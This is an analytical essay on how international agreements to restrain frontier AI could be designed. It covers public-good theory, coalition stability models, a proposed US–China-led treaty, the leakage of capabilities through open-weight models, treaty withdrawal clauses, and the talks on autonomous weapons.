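Economists use the term *public good* for something that benefits everybody, including those who did nothing to provide it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. He imagined a low-lying island where each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so the island's safety depends on the family that builds the lowest section. The reverse is true of a city defended by several anti-missile batteries, because one accurate battery can save it even if the others miss. With more familiar public goods, such as clean air, everyone's contributions add up.

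Suppose three states contribute 5, 3 and 1 units of effort. The good is worth 9 if its value depends on total effort, 1 if it depends on the smallest contribution, and 5 if it depends on the largest. If the state contributing 1 adds another unit, the value rises to 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, but stays at 5 in the third.

The economist Scott Barrett, known for his work on environmental treaties, applied the distinction to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, and the last natural outbreak ended only in 1977, in Somalia. Richer countries had a selfish reason to help pay for vaccination abroad, because they had to keep protecting their own people while the virus survived anywhere. Asteroid defence depends on the strongest participant, and a rich country might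 well pay for it alone.

### Which kind of good AI safety is

Safety research is closest to asteroid defence. If one national institute finds and publishes a reliable test for models that hide their abilities, every other country can use it. A country that stays out only deprives the effort of its own researchers. Incident reporting depends more on total effort, since each extra country that reports gives the others a somewhat better chance of early warning.

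How much an agreement slows frontier AI development depends on the least restrained developer able to reach the frontier. If four companies could build a dangerous model and three of them stop, the fourth can still build it. But only a few states host such companies, and only those states can directly slow development by showing restraint. If Finland, which hosts none, signed a pause, frontier development would continue at the same speed.

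Misuse of released models is hard to contain. Some companies publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Other organisations can then host and modify the model themselves (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), and no government can recall the copies. A single state that let a capable company release dangerous models could therefore undo a ban that every other state observed.

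Downloadable models can already do harm. An October 2026 report found that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, worked backwards from published fixes for the Firefox browser and produced working attacks on six releases before users had received the update. The report is listed on *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

### Barrett's self-enforcing coalition

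No international authority can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stay in one. A treaty therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, which means no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett has built several models of such treaties, mostly for goods that depend on total effort. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) sets out one of the simplest.

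In a model with *N* = 20 identical states, each can choose to act, for instance by restraining its AI companies. Acting lowers a state's own payoff by *c* = 3.5 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by *b* = 1. A state that acts alone gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so none does. If all 20 act, each gets 20 − 3.5 = 16.5.

Suppose each state can now decide whether to join a coalition whose members choose together what is best for the group. When one of the coalition's *k* members acts, it gives up 3.5 and every member, including itself, gains 1, so acting benefits the group only if *k* is at least 3.5. A coalition of three would therefore do nothing, while the members of a coalition of four would all act and get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 each. The 16 outsiders would get 4 each and give up nothing.

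| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | An outsider joins and gets 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | Nobody moves |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | A member leaves and gets 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | A member leaves and gets 9 |
| 20 | 16.5 | – | A member leaves and gets 19 |

A coalition of four is stable because if one member left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver's net benefit would fall from 0.5 to 0. With five or more members, any one can leave knowing that the rest will carry on. In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*.

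The four members and 16 outsiders get a total of 66, compared with 330 if everyone acted. Because the states are identical, nothing in the model determines which four will join. Each would rather be one of the 16, so each has a reason to announce early that it is not interested. Besides insurance, fairness and pressure from suppliers, then, a state may hedge because it expects an agreement to go ahead without its help, even if it thinks the agreement is excellent.

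Lowering the cost of action, *c*, does not help. If *c* fell to 1.5, the stable coalition would shrink to two states and the total gain to 37. If *c* rose to 19.5, all 20 states would join, but they would gain only 10 between them. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) reached the same conclusion with a slightly more general model, in which nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

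Other researchers think this is too pessimistic. Most such models treat joining as a single decision, but *How to cooperate in the emissions game* argues that states that deal with one another repeatedly could sustain the best joint outcome. Barrett answers that this requires a believable threat to punish states that leave. If one state left the group of 20, the other 19 could punish it by giving up their own efforts, but each would then lose the 15.5 it was still getting. They would probably not punish it, and a state that expected this could leave safely.

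Karp and Simon object instead that the small coalition depends on special assumptions about costs. In the example, a fifth member does not change what the first four do. But suppose each member can also take a second, harder step, which costs it 33 and gives every state 4. Nine members would take it, because 9 × 4 = 36, but eight would not, because 8 × 4 = 32. In a coalition of nine, each member gets 9 + 36 − 36.5 = 8.5. A state that left would get only 8, since the others would abandon the second step. Coalitions of four and nine are then both stable. An AI agreement might work this way if it included an expensive inspectorate that only a large group would think worth running.

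### What a club good changes

An outsider that joins a working coalition gives up 3.5 and gets back 1 from its own action, so it loses 2.5. Members can offset this loss by offering a *club good*, a benefit that they can withhold from non-members. If the club good is worth at least *c* − *b* = 2.5 to a state, joining is worthwhile whether the coalition has four members or 19. All 20 states would join, and each would get 16.5 plus the value of the club good. In this model, a penalty of 2.5 for staying out has the same effect, though trade penalties are harder to use in practice.

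For AI, the club good could be access to chips, warnings of new attacks or a vote on safety thresholds. These may be worth little while the club is small. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) examined agreements that tie a public good to trade cooperation. They concluded that at best the link creates a *coordination game*, where a state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

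Suppose that each existing member adds 0.25 to what a newcomer gains from joining the club. Four members can then offer only 1, which is too little to attract anyone, while ten can offer 2.5, which is enough to make every remaining state want to join. The founders therefore need to get from four members to ten, and a minimum participation clause like the one in the Council of Europe convention might help.

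### Where the model fails for AI

In the example, any four states will do, but in practice it matters which states join. Four states without frontier companies would restrain almost nothing, while the United States and China could restrain a great deal by themselves. A country without a frontier company is hardly free-riding when it stays out of a pause, because it has nothing to pause. Inequality between states can also make agreement easier, since a state with a lot to gain can pay others to join.

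A more serious problem is that outsiders may gain from racing. In the example, a state saves 2.5 by staying out, however many others have joined. An AI holdout might gain more, because every competitor that stops leaves it a larger share of the market or a longer military lead. If each restrained state adds 0.5 to the holdout's gain, the club good has to be worth 4.5 once four states have joined and 12 once 19 have. The agreement then becomes harder to complete as it grows, at least where the remaining outsiders can race.

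The assumption that benefits add up also fails for a pause. Suppose that each state gets a benefit of 20 if all 20 states act, and nothing otherwise. A state that leaves is then 16.5 worse off, so full membership is self-enforcing. Total inaction is stable too, since a state acting alone would lose 3.5 and gain nothing. If governments all feared the same AI disaster, they might find a pause easier to keep than a climate treaty. But a state that did not share the fear, or expected to win the race safely, would still want to leave.

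Finally, the model assumes that members do what they promised. Barrett argues that this matters less than it seems, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a treaty that deters states from leaving will also deter them from cheating. This argument holds only for violations the other members can detect. A government could train a forbidden AI model in secret, and the others would not know there was a violation to punish.

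### Whether the United States and China would be enough

If restraint matters only where frontier companies are, two governments might be able to provide most of what is needed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty on that basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

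Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They would also put every cluster of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. The two would have to agree on every new policy, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. They could amend the treaty on their own, while the treaty's other members could only send recommendations. Medium-sized training runs (between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations), even those in a third country, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector.

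Scher and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the number of decision-makers so small. First, no agreement can work without these two countries, because they host most frontier development and their influence would bring in others. Second, a small council can change the rules quickly. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could later add states with significant power or leverage over AI.

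States outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, since members would refuse such sales by default. They could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member states. If a non-member appeared to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres with military force. A state that withdrew would have to give up its large chip clusters and would face the same threat.

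Permission to own chips is a club good, a benefit only members receive, and Scher and colleagues present it as a reason to join. It would be worth a lot to the United Arab Emirates, which wants to host huge data centres, and much less to a country that is content to rent chips.

The draft does not treat two members as enough, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would reach the frontier, probably within a couple of years. They argue that the two powers could start an agreement by themselves and then persuade or force nearly everyone else to comply.

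Persuading other countries to join may be harder than the draft agreement assumes. India refused to join the NPT partly because it gave five countries a higher status, and this draft gives two countries a veto over everyone's AI research. Force is a plausible threat against a small state, but much less so against a nuclear-armed country like India or France. The plan also relies on chip controls, so Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have to cooperate whether or not they had a seat on the council.

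### Leakage through downloadable models

The opposing case is that restricted work moves to wherever the restriction does not apply, which is called *leakage*. Downloadable models make the problem urgent because they are close behind closed models, which companies do not release for download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score on a broad index of tests that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days.

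Three months is at the short end of the estimates. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. The second range may better reflect real ability, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Even so, an agreement that restrained only closed models would probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year.

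Leakage gets worse over time because training a model of a given ability takes less and less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 14 in six, which is fewer than the 16 that their draft lets anyone own unmonitored. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years of such progress at once. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. A holdout that let researchers work freely and publish could help everyone else evade the limits, even if it never trained a large model.

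But the same evidence gives some support to a small core. The best two downloadable models on Raschka's list come from China and the United States, so an agreement between those two countries could cover both models if it dealt with releases. France and Canada are the most likely sources of a leak elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by July 2026 neither France's Mistral AI nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model with the 10²⁶ operations that California's law uses to define the frontier. For now, few states could defeat a ban on dangerous releases, but their number will grow if training keeps getting cheaper.

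A developer may also limit a model's dangerous abilities without any treaty. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot said in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it had measured its model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. This was a useful precaution, but others can retrain the model once they have the weights, and Moonshot could choose not to take the same precaution with its next model.

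Adding members to an agreement cannot undo the release of models that are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, and propose only to limit how much further anyone can train them.

### Whether middle powers are worth recruiting

In January 2026 Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that AI safety campaigners were wasting their efforts on middle powers. Leicht says campaigners want these countries to influence how American and Chinese companies build models, through domestic laws, UN texts or outright pressure. Leicht thinks this was always unlikely to work and is now hopeless, because no American government will let foreigners dictate its AI policy.

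Leicht concedes that the European Union's AI Act contains some useful safety provisions. But if these became a real burden, AI companies could ask Washington to retaliate. Foreign regulation worked better when few politicians were paying attention, and AI is now too prominent to escape their notice. Leicht adds that trying to regulate AI from abroad does harm, because it lets American opponents describe safety as a foreign project and makes campaigners in middle powers look indifferent to their own countries' interests.

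The states that supply the chip industry are an exception, and Leicht grants that they have real leverage. But using it would be "economically suicidal", and any country that joined a plan to threaten the United States would be well rewarded for deserting it. This is a harsher form of the free-rider problem in Barrett's model, because the deserter would be rewarded as well as avoiding the cost.

Leicht would rather see middle powers prepare for AI than try to control its development. They could strengthen their defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and plan for the loss of jobs and tax revenue to foreign companies. A country can do much of this without a treaty, so it would matter less if other states stayed out of one.

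Schwab and colleagues tested part of this argument by examining the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Sixteen of them have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and apart from the European Union, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. This evidence supports Leicht's claim that most middle powers have little power over the companies.

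They are more hopeful, though, because a middle power that cannot write a treaty binding frontier companies on its own can still help build the institutions and procedures a treaty would need, such as testing institutes and reporting channels. It can also close gaps in its own law without waiting for an agreement. This argument is persuasive for work that depends on total effort or on the best single contribution, where a good institute in Singapore or Seoul is useful whatever the United States does. It is less persuasive for a pause, because an institute that finds a dangerous model abroad has no power to stop it.

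Europe may be a partial exception. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether companies can meet European rules with extra paperwork while selling the same model everywhere. If they can, the rules will change little elsewhere. If the rules require changes to the model, a separate European version could cost so much that companies apply the European standard worldwide. The European Union would then influence frontier models without hosting a frontier company, until the US government pushed back.

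In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) gives middle powers a larger role. Tran calls some of them "Technological Swing States" and argues that research on the superpowers overlooks how middle powers shape the global order. The events of 2026 don't settle how much influence they have. Middle powers launched the Call for Control and the Paris Call, but neither has visibly slowed work on a frontier model.

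Leicht has since proposed that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. In an interview with Tom Reed for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht argued that countries without such models will take most of the risks of AI and few of the benefits. If the group succeeded, the United States and China could no longer negotiate a pause without it. This would give the group the influence that Leicht says middle powers lack, but it would also add another potential holdout that could defeat an agreement.

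### Which holdouts can defeat which agreements

A state's diplomatic influence is a poor indicator of how much damage it can do by staying out of an agreement. The table sorts agreements by purpose and assumes that members keep their promises.

| Purpose of the agreement | What success depends on | Holdouts that could defeat it | Holdouts it could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or slow the frontier | Every state able to reach the frontier | The United States or China, and others as costs fall | States with no frontier company and few chips |
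| Prevent the release of dangerous models | The least careful state with a capable developer | Any state that hosts such a developer | States that only use other countries' models |
| Track and control AI chips | Each major supplier and host | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, or a large host that refuses inspection | Small buyers |
| Develop tests and safety methods | The best single effort | None, if one capable country publishes its work | Almost any |
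| Share incident reports | Total effort | None alone, though many together would weaken it | Any single state |

If the aim is to restrain frontier models, the absence of Britain and India from the Call for Control mattered less than that of the United States and China. For shared testing, Britain's absence would be the greater loss, because the country has one of the most experienced testing institutes.

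Middle powers have the most power to obstruct an agreement that relies on chip controls. If the Netherlands stayed outside and sold its lithography machines freely, another non-member could eventually produce chips that no inspector had counted. Building the factories would take years, so members would have time to react, and the United States could withhold the American parts that the machines need. A country that hosts data centres could do damage sooner. If a Gulf state with several large data centres refused inspection, a company from anywhere could rent them for a training run that its own government had banned.

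It is harder to judge whether an agreement needs India. India can do little to defeat a pause today, but it has the engineers to become a frontier developer. By the time an agreement could fail without India, it would probably demand more to join. Founders who expect India to reach the frontier therefore have a reason to offer it good terms early, even though a pause could start without it.

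## The case for a broad, shallow agreement that is easy to leave

Founders who want India or another hesitant state to join early can ask for little at first, let each state opt out of clauses it dislikes, and promise that any member may withdraw. Supporters of this approach expect members to accept stricter rules later, once they trust one another and know more about the technology, but members may never do so.

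### Joining first and tightening later

The usual legal form is a *framework convention*, a treaty in which states agree on a goal, share information and meet regularly but accept few specific limits. They add the limits later in separate treaties called *protocols*, and each state decides whether to join each one.

The best-known success is the effort to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research but did not bind themselves to cut any chemical. Two months later, British scientists published evidence of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The negotiators already had a forum, and by September 1987 they had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to phase those chemicals out.

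This history gives governments a reason to set up even an empty framework for AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. In that case, governments could respond much faster if they already had a treaty and a schedule of meetings.

Climate diplomacy began in the same way but has been less successful. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention of 1992, but the convention's Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for richer countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, but many have been slow to do so. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that new plans were due in February 2025 and that only 57 of 194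 parties had submitted one by September.

Ozone depletion was the easier problem because a few companies made the chemicals that caused it and soon had substitutes to sell. A few companies also make frontier AI, but they have no harmless substitute for a more capable model.

### Clauses that make joining safer

A *reservation* is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change some of the provisions as they apply to it. Negotiators can forbid reservations, and the general law of treaties rules out any that would defeat the treaty's purpose. If an AI treaty allowed reservations, a government that supported incident reporting but objected to inspections could join for the reporting alone.

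Negotiators can also limit a treaty's duration, so that members decide whether to renew it once they know more. The NPT's members, for example, originally agreed to 25 years. Negotiators can also let each member withdraw, and most agreements contain rules for leaving, according to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012). The terms vary a lot: a country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, whereas the Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws (Huikuri, 2023).

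The best survey of such clauses is by Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, who drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN's treaty collection. Random selection matters because scholars usually study famous treaties, which are probably unusual. Koremenos found that negotiators fit the clauses to the problem. When the future is more uncertain, they are more likely to limit a treaty's duration or add an *escape clause*, which lets a member suspend its duties for a time.

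In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos argues that the details of escape and withdrawal clauses make them hard to abuse, and disagrees with scholars who think the clauses simply weaken a treaty. A member may need the others' approval to use an escape clause, for instance, or may have to give long notice before it leaves.

The survey shows how governments write treaties, but it is weaker evidence about whether easy exits attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes that researchers know little about whether withdrawal clauses increase the number of signatories.

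| Agreement | Notice needed to leave | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | North Korea, though many states do not recognise its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Six months, but not during a war | Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania |
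| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after an initial three years | United States, twice |

Few states use exit clauses, but a single withdrawal can end a treaty. Japan's notice in 1934 ended the Washington Naval Treaty for everyone two years later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had only two parties, so it ended when the United States left in 2002.

### What a cheap exit costs

In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to sign now or wait, signing was worth 1 and waiting 5.6, because a signatory had a 30% chance of being bound while its rivals were not. Suppose the state can now withdraw in that case, with a loss of *w* and no benefit from membership. It gets 10 with probability 0.7 and −*w* with probability 0.3, so signing is worth 7 − 0.3*w*. Signing is then better than waiting if *w* is below about 4.7.

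The state signs if *pw*, the expected loss from leaving, is less than (1 − *p*)*d*, the expected loss from joining late. The damage it would suffer by staying bound does not affect the decision, provided that it can leave in time. A state that thinks the bad case is more likely needs an easier exit. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 2, it signs only if *w* is below 2. Exit must also be easier if observers are treated generously, because that lowers *d*. If *p* is 0.3 and *d* falls from 2 to 0.5, *w* must be below about 1.2.

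The notice period counts toward *w*, because a state is still bound after giving notice. Suppose the loss of 30 builds up evenly over two years, at 1.25 a month, and leaving brings no other loss. With three months' notice, the state would lose 3.75 while waiting to leave, so it signs. With four months' notice it would lose 5, so it holds off on signing.

The mine treaty lets members leave in peacetime but not while they are at war. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. After Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, Finland and four other countries that border Russia decided they might need mines again and left in 2025 and early 2026. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave under the treaty's rules, so in 2025 it declared that it was suspending its membership instead. A hedging government would notice that it could not leave in the situation it had wanted insurance against.

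The drawback of an easy exit is that members can leave whenever membership becomes inconvenient. In the example, a member leaves once its losses from being bound exceed 10 + *w*. With *w* at 4, it leaves once they exceed 14. A commercial opportunity or a change of government might cause a loss that large. With *w* at 15, it would stay until its losses exceeded 25, but it would not have signed at all.

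Rivals can use the same exit. If that makes their promises easier to break, the bad case becomes more likely for everyone. Suppose this raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.4. With *w* at 4, signing is now worth 4.4 and waiting 4.8, so the state stays out after all.

Negotiators often try to prevent casual exits by requiring a reason. Under the NPT, a member may leave only if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but each member judges this for itself. North Korea cited American hostility when it left in 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

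### An AI limit with an end date

Finke's July 2026 paper applies these ideas to frontier AI. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computation used to train a model, much as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, while some less capable states remain outside the agreement. The paper considers how the limit should end, a question earlier proposals had mostly neglected.

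None of the older treaties in Finke's survey defines when members have achieved their purpose and can stop. They mainly cover states that want to leave early. Finke therefore compares several possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit, such as a fixed date, a period without AI incidents, or agreement among experts that the models are safe. Finke gives the most weight to whether a condition tracks the real danger, then to national sovereignty, then to whether everyone can verify that the condition has been met, and lastly to precedent.

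Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

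The agreement Finke proposes would be easy to leave but not shallow. It reverses the order of the ozone treaties, in which governments agreed to do research first and cut chemicals later. Finke thinks AI moves too quickly for that, so the limits would come first and members would settle the conditions for lifting them afterwards.

The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines an outsider that buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so members should be free to respond by the time the outsider's data centre is ready. Four months is fairly short compared with the notice periods in the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), about seven in ten of which are longer.

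Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. One of Finke's reasons is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that is an odd precedent because the treaty allowed withdrawal and Japan withdrew.

A larger weakness is that a government that wants the limit to end could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could approve the conditions instead, though the members left out might object to their lower status, as India did with the NPT. Finke also warns that companies confident the limit will lapse could spend the term's final months preparing to race. Four months protects members better against an outsider that still has to build a data centre than against a departing member that already has several.

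### Whether a shallow start leads to depth

Governments keep most of the treaties they join, and some lawyers take this as a sign that states rarely need threats to make them comply. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued instead that compliance is often high because the treaties mostly require what members would have done anyway. A deeper agreement gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

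On this view, we would learn almost nothing from good compliance with a text as undemanding as the New Delhi Declaration. The late climate plans complicate this slightly, because they show that governments can miss even an easy deadline.

In 1998 the same three authors challenged the idea of starting broad. In their model, states want different amounts of cooperation and vote on a common rule. If a few committed states start alone, they can set a demanding rule and admit others as those states come to want more cooperation. If everyone joins at the start, the reluctant states vote for a weak rule and can go on blocking a stronger one.

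Suppose three committed governments want testing rules of strictness 9, 8 and 7, and four reluctant ones want 3, 3, 2 and 2. Without an agreement, none would do any testing. If members adopt the middle preference as a rule for all, the three committed governments on their own would choose 8, for a total strictness of 24. All seven together would choose 3, for a total of only 21.

Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off comes from making every member follow the same rule. If each of the seven governments accepts its own preferred level, the total is 34, and the reluctant members no longer hold the committed ones to a lower level. Real treaties do this to some extent. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits.

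Gilligan's answer, to give countries different duties, suits the parts of AI safety where each country's contribution adds to the total. Countries with frontier AI companies could accept mandatory testing and outside inspection, while the others would only report incidents. India might find these unequal duties easier to accept than the NPT's, since the countries leading in AI would have the heaviest ones.

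The success of a pause depends on the least restrained developer, so strict rules in Norway cannot make up for lax rules in the United States. The advice to start with a core of committed states has the same problem, because it works best when the states that care most are also the ones whose conduct matters most, and for frontier AI they mostly are not.

### Why support for REAIM fell

Deeper commitments seem to have driven states away at the summits on military AI, where endorsements fell in 2026 as the texts became more practical. In the REAIM document, the participants wrote that the time had come for "operationalization" of their earlier principles, and listed tasks such as certifying systems for defined uses and protecting data from tampering.

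The text was more concrete than its predecessors, but the steps remained voluntary, and RSIS notes that the document reflects only two of the five core recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission. The three it leaves out include a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

American policy is the main rival explanation for the fall in support. China endorsed the 2023 text but not the 2024 one, while the United States endorsed both, and total support stayed roughly the same. In 2026 the United States stayed out too, and support fell. This suggests that an American refusal matters more than a Chinese one, but it is a single observation, and both the text and Washington's relations with its European allies changed at the same time.

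The decisions of individual states do not separate the two causes either. Poland and the Baltic states, which dropped out in 2026, might have followed Washington, but they are also rearming against Russia and might have disliked practical limits on new weapons. Ten states endorsed the text after the summit, although neither the text nor the American position had changed, which suggests that neither was a decisive obstacle for them.

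Two smaller explanations are possible. The summit was due in the second half of 2025 but took place in February 2026, and RSIS thinks it lost some momentum because of the delay. Other observers blame a parallel discussion of military AI at the UN General Assembly. RSIS rejects that explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions.

The data cannot show which cause mattered most. A better test would need a new summit where only one thing changed, such as a milder text with the United States still outside.

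### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have tried the broad approach for much longer with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols covers one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers.

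The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met each year from 2014 to 2016 before the parties created a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. As late as 2023, they told the group only to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

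Support for going further grew from 42 countries ready to negotiate on the group's draft in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 seven states proposed 25 days of negotiation on a binding protocol, to finish in 2027. Brazil, one of the seven, had joined none of the four AI texts compared earlier, so a state can evidently stay out of voluntary declarations and still want binding law.

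The parties met in Geneva from 16 November and argued until early on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a detailed account of how the majority gave way, though Løvold favours a treaty.

| When | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
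| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents. The expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding.

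The hesitant states benefited from staying in the negotiations, because outsiders could not have changed the text. They removed wording they disliked, postponed the question of legal force and kept a veto over the result, without promising to change anything they do.

The majority got only part of what it wanted. The group must now draft an instrument, and the major military powers will take part. After the meeting, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the work should clarify which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states could regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). JURIST reports that the Swiss called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

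These talks count against the framework approach's assumption that hesitant states will let others adopt deeper rules. CCW members choose which protocols to accept, so Russia and the United States could have let the others write a sixth protocol and then declined to join it. They resisted it anyway, probably because a treaty among a hundred states would put pressure on those outside it. Hesitant states may therefore use their place in a broad agreement to block deeper rules, even ones that would not bind them.

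An easy exit is most useful in an agreement that can bind members by majority vote, because it makes majority voting tolerable. Under the Montreal Protocol, if members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member. In practice they have agreed without a vote, but each government knows that it cannot block the rest forever. A member that cannot accept the result can leave on a year's notice. The CCW also lets members leave on a year's notice, but they have little reason to do so because each has a veto.

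Frustrated governments can also leave the forum. According to a United Nations record, Austria's delegate told the CCW's 2006 conference that he regretted that five years of work had failed to produce a protocol on anti-vehicle mines. Campaigning states had already gone outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, and they did the same for cluster bombs in 2008. Both treaties are much stricter than anything the CCW was likely to produce, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

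## The case for a club that penalises outsiders

The United States, Russia and China lost no trade by staying out of the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs. Some researchers would keep rules as strict as those in the treaties but penalise states that stay out. Members could refuse to sell outsiders something they need, refuse to buy their products, or bar their companies from members' markets.

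In Barrett's simple model, a penalty for outsiders works as well as a benefit of the same size for members, but real governments react differently to the two. A state that misses a benefit may not mind much, but a state that loses trade may retaliate, accuse members of breaking trade law, learn to make the missing product itself, or buy it from someone else.

### How the ozone treaty treated outsiders

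The negotiators of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* worried that if members made fewer chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, production would move to countries that had not joined. Article 4 therefore limits trade with non-members. From 1990 members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993 they also stopped selling the chemicals to non-members and buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. An OECD paper describes this use of trade restrictions as novel.

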